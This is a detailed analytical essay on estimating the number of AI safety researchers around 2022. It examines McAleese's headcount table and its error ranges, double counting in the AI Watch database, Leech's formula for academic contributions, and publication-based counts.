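McAleese worked partly from publications. For DeepMind, he counted the different people who had written papers the company tagged as safety research. For OpenAI, he had to sort the papers by hand first. This method includes colleagues who helped with a single paper and misses researchers who had not yet published. He estimated 20 people at each company, with a range of 5 to 60 for DeepMind and 5 to 50 for OpenAI. The wide ranges suggest that nobody at either company had given him an exact number.

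## The organisation-by-organisation count of September 2022

McAleese published his own estimate on 28 September 2022. He listed organisations that did AI safety work, estimated how many full-time researchers each one had, added a row for people who worked at none of them, and summed the rows. Readers can therefore check his estimate line by line, which they cannot do with most of the round figures circulating at the time. For each row he gave a lower and an upper bound, which he labelled a 95% confidence interval, and a grade of low, medium or high confidence. The bounds are personal judgements rather than statistical estimates from a sample.

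### Four kinds of evidence

McAleese ranked his evidence from most to least reliable: web pages listing an organisation's researchers, information from people who worked there, publications and posts he had scraped from websites, and LinkedIn's estimates of staff numbers.

A staff page gives names and job titles, so anyone can repeat the count, but it may be out of date and doesn't show how people divide their time. Employees would know about both, which is an argument for relying on them first. The two sources disagreed badly about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Leech had entered about 40 people there in his own earlier count, partly because well-connected people told him it had many more staff than its team page showed. A critic later found nine research staff on the page. McAleese also used the page, entering 10 with an upper bound of 20. If Leech's contacts were right, the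 true number was far above that limit.

The scraping code is public, under the name *ai safety scraping scripts*. McAleese decided by hand which OpenAI papers counted as safety papers but used DeepMind's own safety tags, so the two figures depend on different judgements of what a safety paper is. The instructions also include a step for adding any OpenAI safety-paper authors whom the script missed. They include no check on whether an author still worked at the company, or worked on safety full time.

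LinkedIn is a reasonable last resort. Its staff figures include operations and management, so the counter has to guess what share are researchers. If Wiblin was right that about half the staff of a research organisation are not researchers, using the LinkedIn figure unadjusted would roughly double the count.

McAleese did not record which kind of evidence he used for each row. His replies to readers show that he used websites for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. For most of the other organisations, the confidence grade is the only indication of the evidence he used.

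### Where the 277 came from

The current version of the table has 22 rows. These are the six largest, with the other 16 added together:

| Row | Confidence | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | Medium | 80 | 15–150 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Medium | 25 | 5–50 |
| DeepMind | Medium | 20 | 5–60 |
| OpenAI | Medium | 20 | 5–50 |
| Anthropic | Low | 15 | 5–40 |
| Redwood Research | High | 12 | 10–20 |
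| 16 smaller rows | 11 high, 5 medium | 105 | 54–188 |
| **Total** | **Medium** | **277** | **99–558** |

Six of the smaller rows have 10 people each: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for AI Safety, the Fund for Alignment Research, Conjecture and GoodAI. Most of the rest are university groups, such as those of the machine learning researchers Sam Bowman and Jacob Steinhardt, which have eight people each. The Alignment Research Center, one of the field's best-known organisations, has two people.

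The largest row by far is "Other", which makes up 29% of the total, more than DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together. After readers pointed out that an earlier version of this row overlapped with others, McAleese looked up each author who had posted on the Alignment Forum over about six months and kept only those who did not work at a listed organisation.

A range of 15 to 150 is reasonable for a list of about 80 names. The true number could be higher than 80 because some researchers never post on the forum, or lower because posting there is weak evidence of a full-time job. If about 39% of those listed worked full time, the share Leech found among forum authors in 2020, the row would fall to about 31 and the total to 228. The true share could be higher, since grants for independent work had become easier to get, or lower, since Leech's list included employees of safety organisations, who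 are more likely to work full time.

McAleese rated his confidence as high for 12 rows, which add up to 86 people, or 31% of the total. He rated it as medium for nine rows, which add up to 176 people, and as low only for Anthropic, which adds 15. He was most confident about small specialised organisations, which each add few people to the total, because a staff page provides most of the information needed to count their researchers.

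Many entries also look rounded. Twelve of the 22 are multiples of five, and those twelve account for 225 of the 277 people. Some of them may be exact, but the total can't be relied on to the last digit.

### What changed after readers commented

McAleese revised the table on 29 September and 2 October 2022 in response to comments, and added two rows on 18 February 2023. The total is 277 with those two rows and 272 without them.

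| Row | Earlier entry (range) | Current entry (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 30 (10–60) | 25 (5–50) |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 15 (10–30) | 10 (5–20) |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 10 (10–40) | 10 (5–30) |
| Google Brain and Meta | Apparently 5 each | Removed |
| GoodAI | 10, on the governance list | 10 (5–15) |
| Algorithmic Alignment Group, MIT | None | 5 (3–7) |
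| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, Carnegie Mellon | None | 3 (2–8), from February 2023 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, Prague | None | 2 (2–8), from February 2023 |

He removed Meta and Google Brain, which was then a separate AI laboratory within Google, because he had very little information about them. A reader had said it would be welcome news if either organisation had five people doing recognisable alignment research.

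If the two companies did have five each, the additions in this table brought in 20 people, and the cuts and removals took away the same number. The total stayed the same only by coincidence. Whenever readers' comments led McAleese to revise the estimate for an organisation already on the technical list, he lowered the estimate or its range, or removed the organisation. All the increases came from organisations he had missed or put on the wrong list.

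The comments are also a small test of McAleese's ranges. One reader put the Center for Human-Compatible AI at about six, below the original lower bound of 10, and the Future of Humanity Institute at four, below even the revised bound of 5. McAleese's own recount for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute matched his original lower bound. A 95% interval should miss the truth about one time in 20, so three results at or beyond the edge suggest that the original lower bounds were too high. The evidence is limited, because the reader chose which rows to challenge and defined alignment research more narrowly than McAleese did.

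GoodAI's entry is also puzzling. McAleese moved the company from the governance list to the technical list after a reader noticed that its research plan did not mention policy, but he left the estimate at 10 people. A count of governance researchers should not turn into an equal count of technical researchers, so the 10 was probably a guess at the size of the relevant staff, whatever they did. He nevertheless graded the estimate high confidence.

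### How wide the range should be

McAleese got the range of 99 to 558 by adding up all the lower bounds and then all the upper bounds. The result is a 95% interval only if the estimates in every row are wrong in the same direction and to the same degree. For the true total to be 99, his estimates for "Other", DeepMind, Redwood and almost everything else would all have to be too high by the largest amount he thought plausible. If the errors were unrelated, and each row had a 2.5% chance of being at or below its lower bound, the chance of this happening in all 22 rows would be less than one in 10³⁵.

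When independent estimates are added, their errors partly cancel. Suppose two groups each have 20 researchers, give or take 10. If one estimate is too high, the other is as likely to be too low as too high, so the total is much less likely to be off by 20 than either estimate is to be off by 10. Adding the bounds, which gives 40, give or take 20, therefore overstates the uncertainty. The standard rule for independent errors, called adding in quadrature, is to square the half-widths of the ranges, add the squares and take the square root. This gives √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so the total is 40, give or take 14.

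A row's half-width is half the distance between its bounds: 67.5 for "Other", 27.5 for DeepMind and 5 for Redwood. The squares of all 22 half-widths add up to about 7,066, and the square root of that is 84. If the rows were independent, the interval would be 277 ± 84, or 193 to 361. The published range has a half-width of 229.5, nearly three times as large.

The "Other" row accounts for 64% of the 7,066. Removing all uncertainty about that row would reduce the margin from 84 to 50, while doing the same for the 12 high-confidence rows would reduce it only to about 83. The best use of a few days spent improving the estimate would therefore have been to find out which forum authors worked full time.

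The rows were not independent, however. McAleese applied one idea of a full-time safety researcher throughout, so a stricter idea would lower many rows together. It is possible to see how far they might fall from figures other people suggested:

- "Other" would drop from 80 to 31 at Leech's full-time share.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI would drop from 25 to 6, and the Future of Humanity Institute from 10 to 4, by the critical reader's count.
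- OpenAI would drop from 20 to about 8. In a 2023 exchange under the post about how few people there worked on long-term risks, one participant guessed that its alignment team had earlier had only 5 to 10 members.

These four changes alone reduce the total to 191, just outside the interval that assumes independence. Under that assumption, a total that low should be very unlikely, yet applying a narrower definition consistently to four rows is enough to produce it. A looser definition, such as one that counts everyone at the AI companies who worked on the safety of current products, would likewise raise several rows together.

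The JCGM, an international committee that publishes guidance on measurement, accordingly tells people who combine uncertainties to include covariances when the inputs are correlated. A covariance measures how far two errors tend to move together. If every pair of rows has the same correlation ρ, the half-width of the total is

√[(1 − ρ) × 7,066 + ρ × 229.5²]

This gives a half-width of 84 if the correlation ρ is 0, 136 if it is 0.25, 173 if it is 0.5, and 229.5, the half-width of the published range, if it is 1. Nobody has measured the correlation, but even a modest 0.25 widens the interval to about 140 to 410. A range close to that is more believable than either extreme.

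Some errors offset each other. If McAleese listed someone from Conjecture under "Other", the "Other" count is one too high and the Conjecture count one too low, but the total is right. Such misplacements lower the correlation for the row that matters most, though probably not by enough to outweigh the effect of a shared definition.

The published range is also lopsided, extending 178 below the estimate of 277 and 281 above it. He thought large underestimates were more plausible than large overestimates, especially for the AI companies. Combining the downward and upward gaps separately, again as if the rows were independent, gives a range of about 203 to 374. None of these intervals accounts for organisations missing from the list, which he acknowledged could make the true figure higher.

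Hilton reused the table a few months later, with small changes to the categories, and treated the resulting range of 110 to 552 as a 90% interval. The bounds for each row were meant to cover 95%, and adding them makes the total range too wide, so calling it a 90% interval made the estimate look even less certain than McAleese had intended.

### Three hundred researchers, or about a hundred

McAleese rounded 277 technical researchers up to 300, 86 non-technical researchers up to 100, and the combined 363 up to 400. Rounding up is defensible, partly because he had probably missed some organisations and partly because his ranges extend further above the estimates than below them, which makes the average higher than the best guess. For example, if the probability in each row rises in a straight line from the lower bound to the estimate and then falls in a straight line to the upper bound, the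 average total for technical researchers is (99 + 277 + 558) ÷ 3, or about 311.

In his conclusion, though, he wrote that "to be conservative" the correct order of magnitude for full-time AI safety researchers was around 100. He expected it to reach 1,000 within a few years.

This is compatible with the table if "order of magnitude" means the number of digits, because 277 and 363 both have three. If it means the nearest power of ten by ratio, the dividing line between 100 and 1,000 is about 316, which is roughly 3.16 times 100 and 1,000 divided by 3.16. The 277 technical researchers would then round to 100. But his sentence was about AI safety researchers in general, so the relevant figure is 363, which rounds to 1,000.

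The figure of 100 does not fit his count if it means an actual number of people. It could be the number of technical researchers alone only if practically every row were at its lower bound, and it is below his range of 140 to 761 for technical and non-technical researchers together.

It is also strange to call the lower number "conservative", because a smaller field looks more neglected. Under the 1/N rule, someone who took the 100 literally would value one more researcher 3.6 times as highly as someone who used the table's 363. Rounding up would have been the cautious choice for a person deciding whether to join the field. One reader of the post had been telling people that there were between a hundred and a thousand AI safety researchers, a less precise estimate that contains his whole range.

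## People counted twice and people left out

Adding up organisations' headcounts gives the right total only if every researcher belongs to exactly one organisation. Many people in this field had two posts, changed employer, or studied in one place and trained in another. In May 2023, Rice listed 167 people in the AI Watch database under two or more organisations. They appeared about 420 times in total, so adding up the organisations' lists would have counted each of them about two and a half times on average. Many of these posts were advisory or had ended, but staff pages and old papers often don't show that.

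### How one person enters a total twice

Researchers with joint posts can be counted more than once. Rice lists Pieter Abbeel under OpenAI, the University of California, Berkeley, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. A count in full-time equivalents can divide his time among the three, but someone copying names from three websites would count him three times. McAleese's table may contain a similar case. One reader noticed that Andrew Critch was one of the two people at Encultured AI, a small company, and also one of the two researchers at the Berkeley center. The table lists two people at Encultured and 25 at the center, and McAleese did not mention deducting Critch from either.

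Students and trainees are also easy to count twice. A doctoral student who spends a summer in a training programme may be listed on both the university's website and the programme's. In a comment on McAleese's post, Thomas Kwa recalled that SERI MATS had about six mentors as well as its 31 fellows. Mentors usually have a research job elsewhere, so anyone who counted the programme as 37 people would probably count most of the mentors twice.

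People who change employers can be counted twice if the old employer's list keeps their names. This happened when people left OpenAI for Anthropic from 2021 onwards. Of the 27 people Rice lists at Anthropic, nine also appear under OpenAI. A tenth, Chris Olah, appears under OpenAI as "Christopher Olah", so the database lists him as two people.

Papers also stay online after their authors leave a company, so McAleese could have counted a researcher he found through a 2020 OpenAI paper at both companies if that person moved in 2021. Not all ten did safety research, but if four people were counted twice, the duplicates would make up more than a tenth of the 35 researchers he estimated for the two companies.

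### AI Watch and its 778 names

Issa Rice began building AI Watch in October 2017. Rice wrote the website's code, three other people contributed data, and one of them, Vipul Naik, also paid for some of the work. The database records people, organisations and the positions people have held at them, with start and end dates where known. Contributors entered the data by hand from current and archived staff pages, LinkedIn, blog posts and Facebook.

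Rice had no firm rules for inclusion, but mainly looked for people who had publicly produced something new about AI safety, such as an academic paper, a couple of blog posts or a substantial comment. Rice also added office managers at safety organisations and people whose names came up often in discussions or on lists of workshop participants. If it was unclear which employees of an AI company or a catastrophic-risk institute worked on AI safety, Rice added all of them. These choices are reasonable for a directory, because users can skip the entries they don't need, but they make the list a poor count of AI safety researchers.

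The May 2023 list for OpenAI has 326 names, including the investor Reid Hoffman, while McAleese estimated that OpenAI had 20 safety researchers. The Future of Life Institute's list includes the actor Morgan Freeman and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had died five years earlier. DeepMind employed more people than OpenAI, but its list has only 21 names, including the economist Jeffrey Sachs.

Departures were harder to track than arrivals. About 73% of the 7,982 positions in the database had no end date, and a user could not tell which of these were current jobs and which had ended years before. The total included positions outside AI safety, because the database also serves a sister site, Org Watch, that covers them.

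The instructions for AI Watch contributors include several checks for such errors. One search finds people who seem to hold two current positions at the same organisation, which often means that an end date is missing. Another looks for different first names with the same surname, but only within one organisation, so it would not have connected the two Olahs. Some name variants within an organisation also remained, such as "Jaan Tallinn" and "Jan Tallinn", which both have entries under the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

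In 2020, Gavin Leech took a raw count of 778 people from AI Watch and warned that many were inactive or worked on existential risk in general. The count probably also missed people who had entered the field after the last big update in 2018. But the overcount was clearly much larger than the undercount, because 778 was 21 times the number of Alignment Forum authors Leech knew to be working full time.

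AI Watch still left out some organisations after it had grown. By May 2023 it had 21 names for Conjecture, which a reader had failed to find there six months earlier, but no entry for the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021. Rice listed Christiano under nine other organisations, more than any other person. Hilton, who used AI Watch for one of his estimates, warned that it could make the result too low by missing organisations or too high by including duplicates and people who had left.

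### The other lists Leech compared

Leech set AI Watch beside three other lists in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*:

| List | People | Who was on it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum | 94 | People who had posted since late 2018; Leech knew 37 to be full time |
| Larks's review | About 110 | AI researchers who published in 2019 |
| 80,000 Hours AI safety email group | 400 | Almost entirely junior people |
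| AI Watch | 778 | Anyone who met Rice's loose criteria, including inactive people |

The longer lists are longer mostly because they were easier to get onto. Joining an email group takes a minute and shows only interest, while publishing research usually takes months. But someone who publishes may not be a full-time researcher.

Larks wrote *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* to assess the output of safety organisations for potential donors, so there was less reason to include researchers whose organisations were not seeking donations. Leech counted about 50 paper-sized pieces of work in the review, excluding private research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A list of authors would omit anyone there who worked only on private projects that year.

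The count of 37 full-time researchers on the forum is the most useful of the four figures for measuring the field, although it relies on Leech's knowledge alone. He was in a good position to recognise specialists, but some of the other 57 authors may have worked full time without his knowing.

He gave no figure for the overlap between the forum and the review. Together, the two lists contain about 110 people if every forum author was also in the review, and about 204 if nobody was on both. If the full-time share was the same as on the forum, 204 people would include about 80 full-time researchers, compared with the 43 estimated from the review alone. Neither estimate includes people missing from both lists. The true number of full-time researchers on the two lists is probably nearer 43, because active researchers were likely to be on both.

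Leech also avoided counting university specialists twice when he estimated how much academics contributed to AI safety. He thought that perhaps a third of specialist safety work took place at universities, and he left that share out of the academic total.

### McAleese's Alignment Forum row

The best-documented case of double counting is in the first version of McAleese's table, which had a row for the Alignment Forum as well as rows for organisations. The Alignment Forum row probably had 50 people, because the table behind his model of the field's growth still uses that number. McAleese had already found that 15% of the people who posted about AI safety on LessWrong also had Alignment Forum accounts, and had subtracted them from the LessWrong total. But he could not use that comparison to identify forum authors who were also counted under organisations.

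On 30 September 2022, two days after publication, Kwa pointed out that most forum authors were not independent. He went through eight authors of the year's top posts:

- Four worked at organisations with their own rows: Paul Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, Eliezer Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Victoria Krakovna at DeepMind, and someone who posted as "janus" at Conjecture.
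- One worked at Open Philanthropy and another at SERI MATS, so whether they were duplicates depended on how McAleese had counted those organisations.
- One was independent, and Kwa did not know the last one's employer.

Kwa concluded that McAleese had counted four or five of the top authors twice. If half the people in the row were counted twice, its total was 25 too high. That is probably an overestimate, because people who wrote top posts were more likely to have a research job than people who posted once.

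On 2 October McAleese replaced the row of 50 people with a hand-checked "Other" row of about 80. The new row is larger because it also covers trainees and academics who were not in any listed group, so it is hard to tell how many duplicates the correction removed.

McAleese's analysis of how often people posted gives a rough estimate of how many he removed. He fitted a curve to six months of forum posts, with about 80 authors writing one post, 16 writing two and 6 writing three. Extending the curve gives about 115 authors in all. If 80 of those 115 had no listed employer, he removed the other 35 or so, about 30%. Keeping them would have raised his final total from 277 to about 312. The estimate is shaky because he also described the 80 as everyone who had posted. That would mean he removed nobody, which cannot be right if Krakovna and the others had posted during those months.

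Some people may be on both McAleese's technical and governance lists. He gave Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student, as an example of someone under "Other" on the technical list. Rice lists Hobbhahn under Epoch, which has four people on McAleese's governance list. If Hobbhahn is one of the four, the combined total of 363 counts him twice, though the technical total counts him only once.

### Missing organisations and missing people

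McAleese added three university groups after publishing his table, and his later work suggests that he had missed more. His 2025 count includes eight university groups that he dated to 2022 or earlier but that have no row in the 2022 table. Together they had about 70 full-time equivalents in 2025, but they were probably smaller in 2022, and the table's "Other" category may already have included some of their members.

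The largest of the eight is the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which McAleese dated to 2018 and credited with 20 full-time equivalents. Leaving it out in 2022 may have been correct under McAleese's rule, which required an aim of reducing existential risk. When Leech looked at the center in 2020, it was working on many topics relevant to safety but did not mention alignment or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

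Company employees who do not publish are harder to find than university groups. McAleese counted paper authors at DeepMind and OpenAI, which would miss an engineer who tested models for dangerous behaviour and reported only to colleagues. Outside counts of these teams still seemed low in 2025, when McAleese estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 full-time equivalents and a reader thought its safety team had more than 40 people.

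Researchers outside the English-speaking network could be missing from every list. The Alignment Forum's discussions are in English, and Rice and McAleese gathered names largely from English-language websites. The 152 organisations Rice listed in 2023 include one university in Hong Kong and none in mainland China, although Tsinghua University published hundreds of articles that fit a broad definition of AI safety. Rice had 34 names for GoodAI in Prague and 31 for FLOWERS, a French robotics group, so distance alone does not explain the gap. Researchers in Europe were more likely than those in China to attend the same workshops and post on the same websites as researchers in Berkeley or Oxford. By 2025 McAleese had added a group at Peking University, with 10 full-time equivalents, and dated it to 2022.

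After the correction to the forum row, omissions were probably a bigger problem for his technical total than duplicates. The easily identified duplicates that remain involve a handful of people, while counting even a third of the eight university groups' 2025 staff would add more than 20. Both errors are small compared with his uncertainty about who counts as a full-time safety researcher.

### What two overlapping lists can show

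Someone with two lists can use the number of names on both to estimate how many people are on neither. Ecologists count animals the same way. For example, they mark and release some fish, then later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose a forum list has 120 researchers, a list from staff pages has 100, and 40 people are on both. These numbers are invented. Adding the lists gives 220, and removing the duplicates leaves 180 different people. The forum list contains 40 of the 100 people on the staff pages. If it contains the same share of all researchers, its 120 names are 40% of the field:

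total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 120 × 100 ÷ 40 = 300

Subtracting the 180 known people leaves 120 on neither list.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. This is not true of the safety lists. Someone with a job in Berkeley who publishes in English and knows other researchers is more likely to be on all of them than a student in Beijing. Suppose the true total is 300, but half the researchers are well connected and half are not:

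| Invented example | Well connected | Less connected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| On the forum list | 105 | 15 | 120 |
| On the staff-page list | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| On both | 63 | 1 | 64 |
| On neither | 18 | 126 | 144 |

The lists are as long as before, but they now share 64 names because both consist mostly of well-connected people. The formula gives 120 × 100 ÷ 64, or about 188 researchers, when there are 300. By that estimate, 32 people are missing from both lists, but the true number is 144. People who could never be on either list do not affect the calculation, so the answer would still be 188 if there were another 100 of them.

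Errors in the lists can push the estimate the other way. If someone comparing them doesn't recognise that Chris and Christopher Olah are the same man, the overlap will be too small and the estimated total too high. Including AI Watch's inactive people would have a similar effect, since they lengthen one list but rarely appear on a list of current authors. McAleese's "Other" row cannot serve as one of the lists, because he removed everyone who worked at a listed organisation. The original forum list, which still includes employed authors, would be much more useful.

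Leech's lists of 94 forum authors and about 110 published researchers suit the formula better. If they shared 60 names, the formula would give about 172 people, and if they shared 40, about 259. The total would count people who posted or published, whether or not they worked full time. It would probably still be too low, because Larks published the review on the Alignment Forum and was more likely to notice people who posted there.

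## Adding university researchers to the count

Comparing lists misses researchers who would never appear on any of them, such as a professor who makes image recognition more reliable but gives no thought to existential risk. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech argued that many such academics still helped with safety through their work, and that their combined contribution was at least of the same order of magnitude as that of dedicated researchers.

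He first notes that the dedicated field is small, even compared with a single academic subfield. He then argues that part of ordinary university research counts as safety research, because some work that makes AI more capable also makes existing systems safer, and some work on the safety of existing systems will help with much more advanced ones. Since so many academics work on AI, even a small part of their work could be large compared with the dedicated field.

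The step from existing systems to advanced ones is the most contested. Leech needed to assume only that some work on current systems would transfer to aligning artificial general intelligence. His best example is transparency research, which academics were pursuing for their own reasons and which was a core mechanism in 6 of the 11 alignment proposals that the researcher Evan Hubinger had recently summarised.

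### Leech's formula

Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI. He then used this formula for the share of their work that was relevant to long-term safety:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- SR: the relevant share of academic AI research
- C: the share of AI research that is about capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do
- S: the share of AI research that is about short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems
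- CS: the share of capabilities research that overlaps with short-term safety
- SL: the share of short-term safety research that overlaps with long-term safety, meaning the control of artificial general intelligence

Multiplying SR by the size of the field gives a number of academics. Leech then applied an 80% discount, so that five academics doing adjacent work count as one dedicated researcher.

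He entered his values for the four shares in an online model and did not include them in the post. *Introduction to effective altruism* later quoted a range of 270 to 830 full-time equivalents from his work. The values below are illustrative and not his.

Suppose that in a field of 84,000 academics, 95% (79,800) work on capabilities (C) and 5% (4,200) work on short-term safety (S). If a tenth of capabilities work overlaps with short-term safety (CS), it adds the equivalent of 7,980 people, for a short-term safety total of 12,180. If a tenth of that total also bears on long-term safety (SL), the result is about 1,220 people, or about 240 after the discount.

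| Illustrative values | Relevant academics | After 80% discount |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,220 | 240 |
| Field of 103,000 | 1,490 | 300 |
| S halved to 2.5%, C raised to 97.5% | 1,030 | 210 |
| CS halved to 5% | 820 | 160 |
| SL halved to 5% | 610 | 120 |

Halving SL halves the answer because SL multiplies both parts of the formula. Leech acknowledged that if short-term and long-term safety were separate problems, the relevance of academic work would be close to zero. Because the uncertainties compound, halving S, CS and SL together reduces the discounted answer to about 60, and doubling them raises it to about 940. Nobody has measured CS or SL, and Leech warned that the average results of his own model were "not to be trusted".

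The size of the field is also uncertain, though this affects the estimate less. *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) used a dataset with nearly 54,000 authors of AI papers in 2019, and Todd later settled on 40,000 people working on new advances in AI. With the same illustrative shares, these totals would give about 160 and 120 people after the discount.

Even then, the result is not quite a number of full-time equivalents, because the formula divides up research, while the 84,000 are people, many of whom also teach. If they spent half their working time on research, the 240 would amount to 120 full-time equivalents.

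Leech still considered his approach conservative because it excluded specialist safety groups at universities, academics outside technical AI research, and everyone in industry, which he estimated published about a tenth as much AI research as academia. One reader, who was helping to deploy AI models in hospital radiology clinics, thought industry was a serious omission. The reader's team had to build extra models to catch unusual images, and the reader argued that almost every company deploying machine learning had similar robustness problems. Leech agreed that industry was more significant and asked whether the reader knew how much unpublished work there was.

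### How much indirect work is worth

Leech set the discount at 80% for the sake of argument and considered it very high. Buck Shlegeris, who later co-founded Redwood Research, thought it was much too low. In a comment on the post, he estimated that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the safety work, weighted by value.

The worked example implies almost exactly the reverse. If there were 100 dedicated researchers, the academics, discounted to the equivalent of 240, would do 71% of the work. For the dedicated researchers to do 70%, the 1,220 academics would have to count as only 43, a discount of about 96.5%.

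Shlegeris's 70% was also a judgement, and he gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions. Leech replied that weighting by value was clearly better than counting heads, and that he had used headcount because it was relatively easy. He asked whether anyone had done a review of the field's contributions that would make such weighting possible.

The closest thing to evidence was a short list in Leech's post of academic work with implications for alignment. It included AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent from 2000, and inverse reinforcement learning. Shlegeris counted nine items from two decades and pointed out that Leech considered two pieces of dedicated work from 2019 alone more significant than any of them, which seemed inconsistent with Leech's claim about relative productivity. Leech answered that he had not searched systematically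 and had listed what he happened to know. This is fair, since the two pieces came from Larks's review, which he called exhaustive. But it also means that his list can't show that academics did as much as the dedicated researchers.

Shlegeris favored a larger discount mainly because he thought alignment probably requires "really focused attention". He expected people trying to do something else to produce little that helped with some of the core problems. Leech thought it would be useful to divide the problem into parts and see where indirect work helped least, but he was reluctant to add parameters to a model when the number it had already made him nervous. He suspected that he and Shlegeris also disagreed about how well general AI research skills transfer to alignment. Leech had assumed that they transfer fairly well.

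Another reader, who signed as Vojta, asked how much less useful research becomes when the person doing it doesn't know about existential risk. Vojta thought the loss might be only 10% but would not have been surprised by 98%. Those discounts would reduce the 1,220 academics to the equivalent of about 1,100 or 24 people. Vojta concluded that if the loss is large, there is a lot to gain from persuading academics to work on the same topics for the right reasons.

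A single discount probably doesn't suit all university research. Shlegeris's argument is convincing for problems that only arise with very advanced systems, because someone improving today's products has no reason to work on them. It is weaker for transparency, where academics and safety researchers want some of the same methods. This division is also open to dispute. One commenter expected progress on hard mathematical and philosophical questions to come by chance from academics free to explore, while the safety of a huge engineering project would depend on its engineers.

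Adding up researchers also hides shortages in particular topics. Another reader noted that work on one part of the problem cannot always substitute for work on another. If a safe system needs both robustness and alignment, a thousand more academics working on robustness do not make up for a shortage of alignment researchers. Leech accepted this and said he had not meant to imply that direct work was unnecessary.

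### Whether other problems have hidden researchers too

Todd agreed with Leech's central point but said it applied to most of the problems 80,000 Hours studied, because almost any small field has a large one next to it. For example, few people work directly on slowing ageing, but much of biomedical research contributes to it. Counting adjacent researchers would therefore lower the priority of AI safety only if it got more help from adjacent fields than other problems got from theirs. Todd thought this was probably true compared with climate change, which already looks large, but perhaps not compared with other very small fields.

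Leech conceded that the ranking of problems would not change if every problem received the same proportion of indirect help. But he thought the absolute amount still mattered for planning, because safety researchers would want to know whether thousands of capable people were about to join them.

Todd's point is decisive for comparing problems, because the 80,000 Hours framework normally counts only direct effort under neglectedness and allows for indirect effort under solvability. Counting Leech's academics under neglectedness without adjusting solvability therefore penalises AI safety twice. The penalty would be modest, since going from 100 researchers to 340 lowers the neglectedness score by about one point.

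Leech also thought there was a good chance that academics would eventually do far more safety work than the dedicated researchers, because junior academics were increasingly interested and companies would need safer products. One commenter found it plausible that industry would get involved but academia never would. Later events partly support the commenter. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, AI companies and nonprofits increasingly do the safety work that universities might have done, because they have more resources and move faster.

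### What publications can and cannot measure

Publications are a more direct way to measure university research because they are public. The largest dataset comes from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which defines AI safety broadly. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or about 2% of all AI research. Output grew by 315% over the period.

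If the growth was steady, about 9,000 of those articles appeared in 2022. McAleese's 277 technical researchers would each have had to write more than 30 to produce them all, so most of the articles must have come from people he did not count. Leech was right that a lot of related work was going on outside the dedicated field, but the article count does not measure how much that work helped with long-term safety.

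Replacing the guess for S in the worked example with ETO's 2%, and setting C to 98%, lowers the discounted answer from about 240 to about 200. But ETO's definition includes some work that also improves capabilities, such as research on robustness. If the 2% covers all of that overlap, the first part of the formula adds nothing, and the answer falls to about 34. The true number is probably between 34 and 200, if SL really is 10%. ETO's percentage also differs between countries. Semafor, a news site that reported on ETO's study in 2024, gave 5% for American authors and 1% for Chinese authors.

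ETO's total depends on a classifier that makes many mistakes. Its staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand, and when other researchers independently labelled 256 of them, the two sets of labels agreed only 75% of the time. ETO's *Documentation* for the database reports that, in testing, about 73% of the articles the classifier marked as safety research were safety research, and that it found about 80% of the true safety articles. If those rates held for all 30,000 articles, about 8,000 would be false positives and the classifier would have missed about 5,500 real ones, giving a corrected total of about 27,500. The two kinds of error largely cancel out in the total, but a list of authors drawn from these articles would still include thousands of people who had not written safety research.

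The broad definition matters more than the errors. In ETO's data for 2019 to 2024, the ten companies with the most safety articles include IBM, Tencent and the German engineering company Robert Bosch, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Adding up the organisations' figures would also count joint articles more than once, because ETO credits each article in full to every organisation with an author on it.

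Earlier work shows a similar pattern. In *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched academic databases for papers up to 2019 on topics such as value alignment, fairness and robustness. They found that interpretability and explainable AI contributed most to the field's growth. Much of that work may have little value for long-term safety. The reader who worked with radiology clinics believed that over 90% of explainability research did very little to reveal how AI models work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, found that many papers concerned safe reinforcement learning, which tries to let systems learn by trial and error without doing damage.

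A narrower search gives far fewer papers, but the result depends heavily on how the search is done. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 707 alignment papers from a preprint server and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum. The number of preprints seemed to drop sharply after 2019. They suspected that they were missing recent work, so they trained a classifier to find more. With the 4,621 papers it added, the count showed rapid growth instead of a drop. But the classifier was only moderately good at distinguishing alignment papers from the papers they cited. Given one of each, it scored the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time.

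Author counts are just as hard to convert into a number of full-time researchers. Most authors in the collection had written fewer than five articles, while Stuart Armstrong had written at least 239. The most prolific author on aligning AI agents was Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor known mainly for his work on robot learning. Many of his papers are relevant to alignment, but he is not necessarily a full-time safety researcher.

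Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, provide the clearest evidence of how many authors are only occasional contributors. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and sorted the authors by the keywords in their papers:

| Authors' papers matched | One or more papers | Two or more papers |
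|---|---|---|
| Safety keywords only | 9,634 | 1,233 |
| Ethics keywords only | 7,264 | 1,003 |
| Both | 3,792 | 2,328 |
| **Total** | **20,690** | **4,564** |

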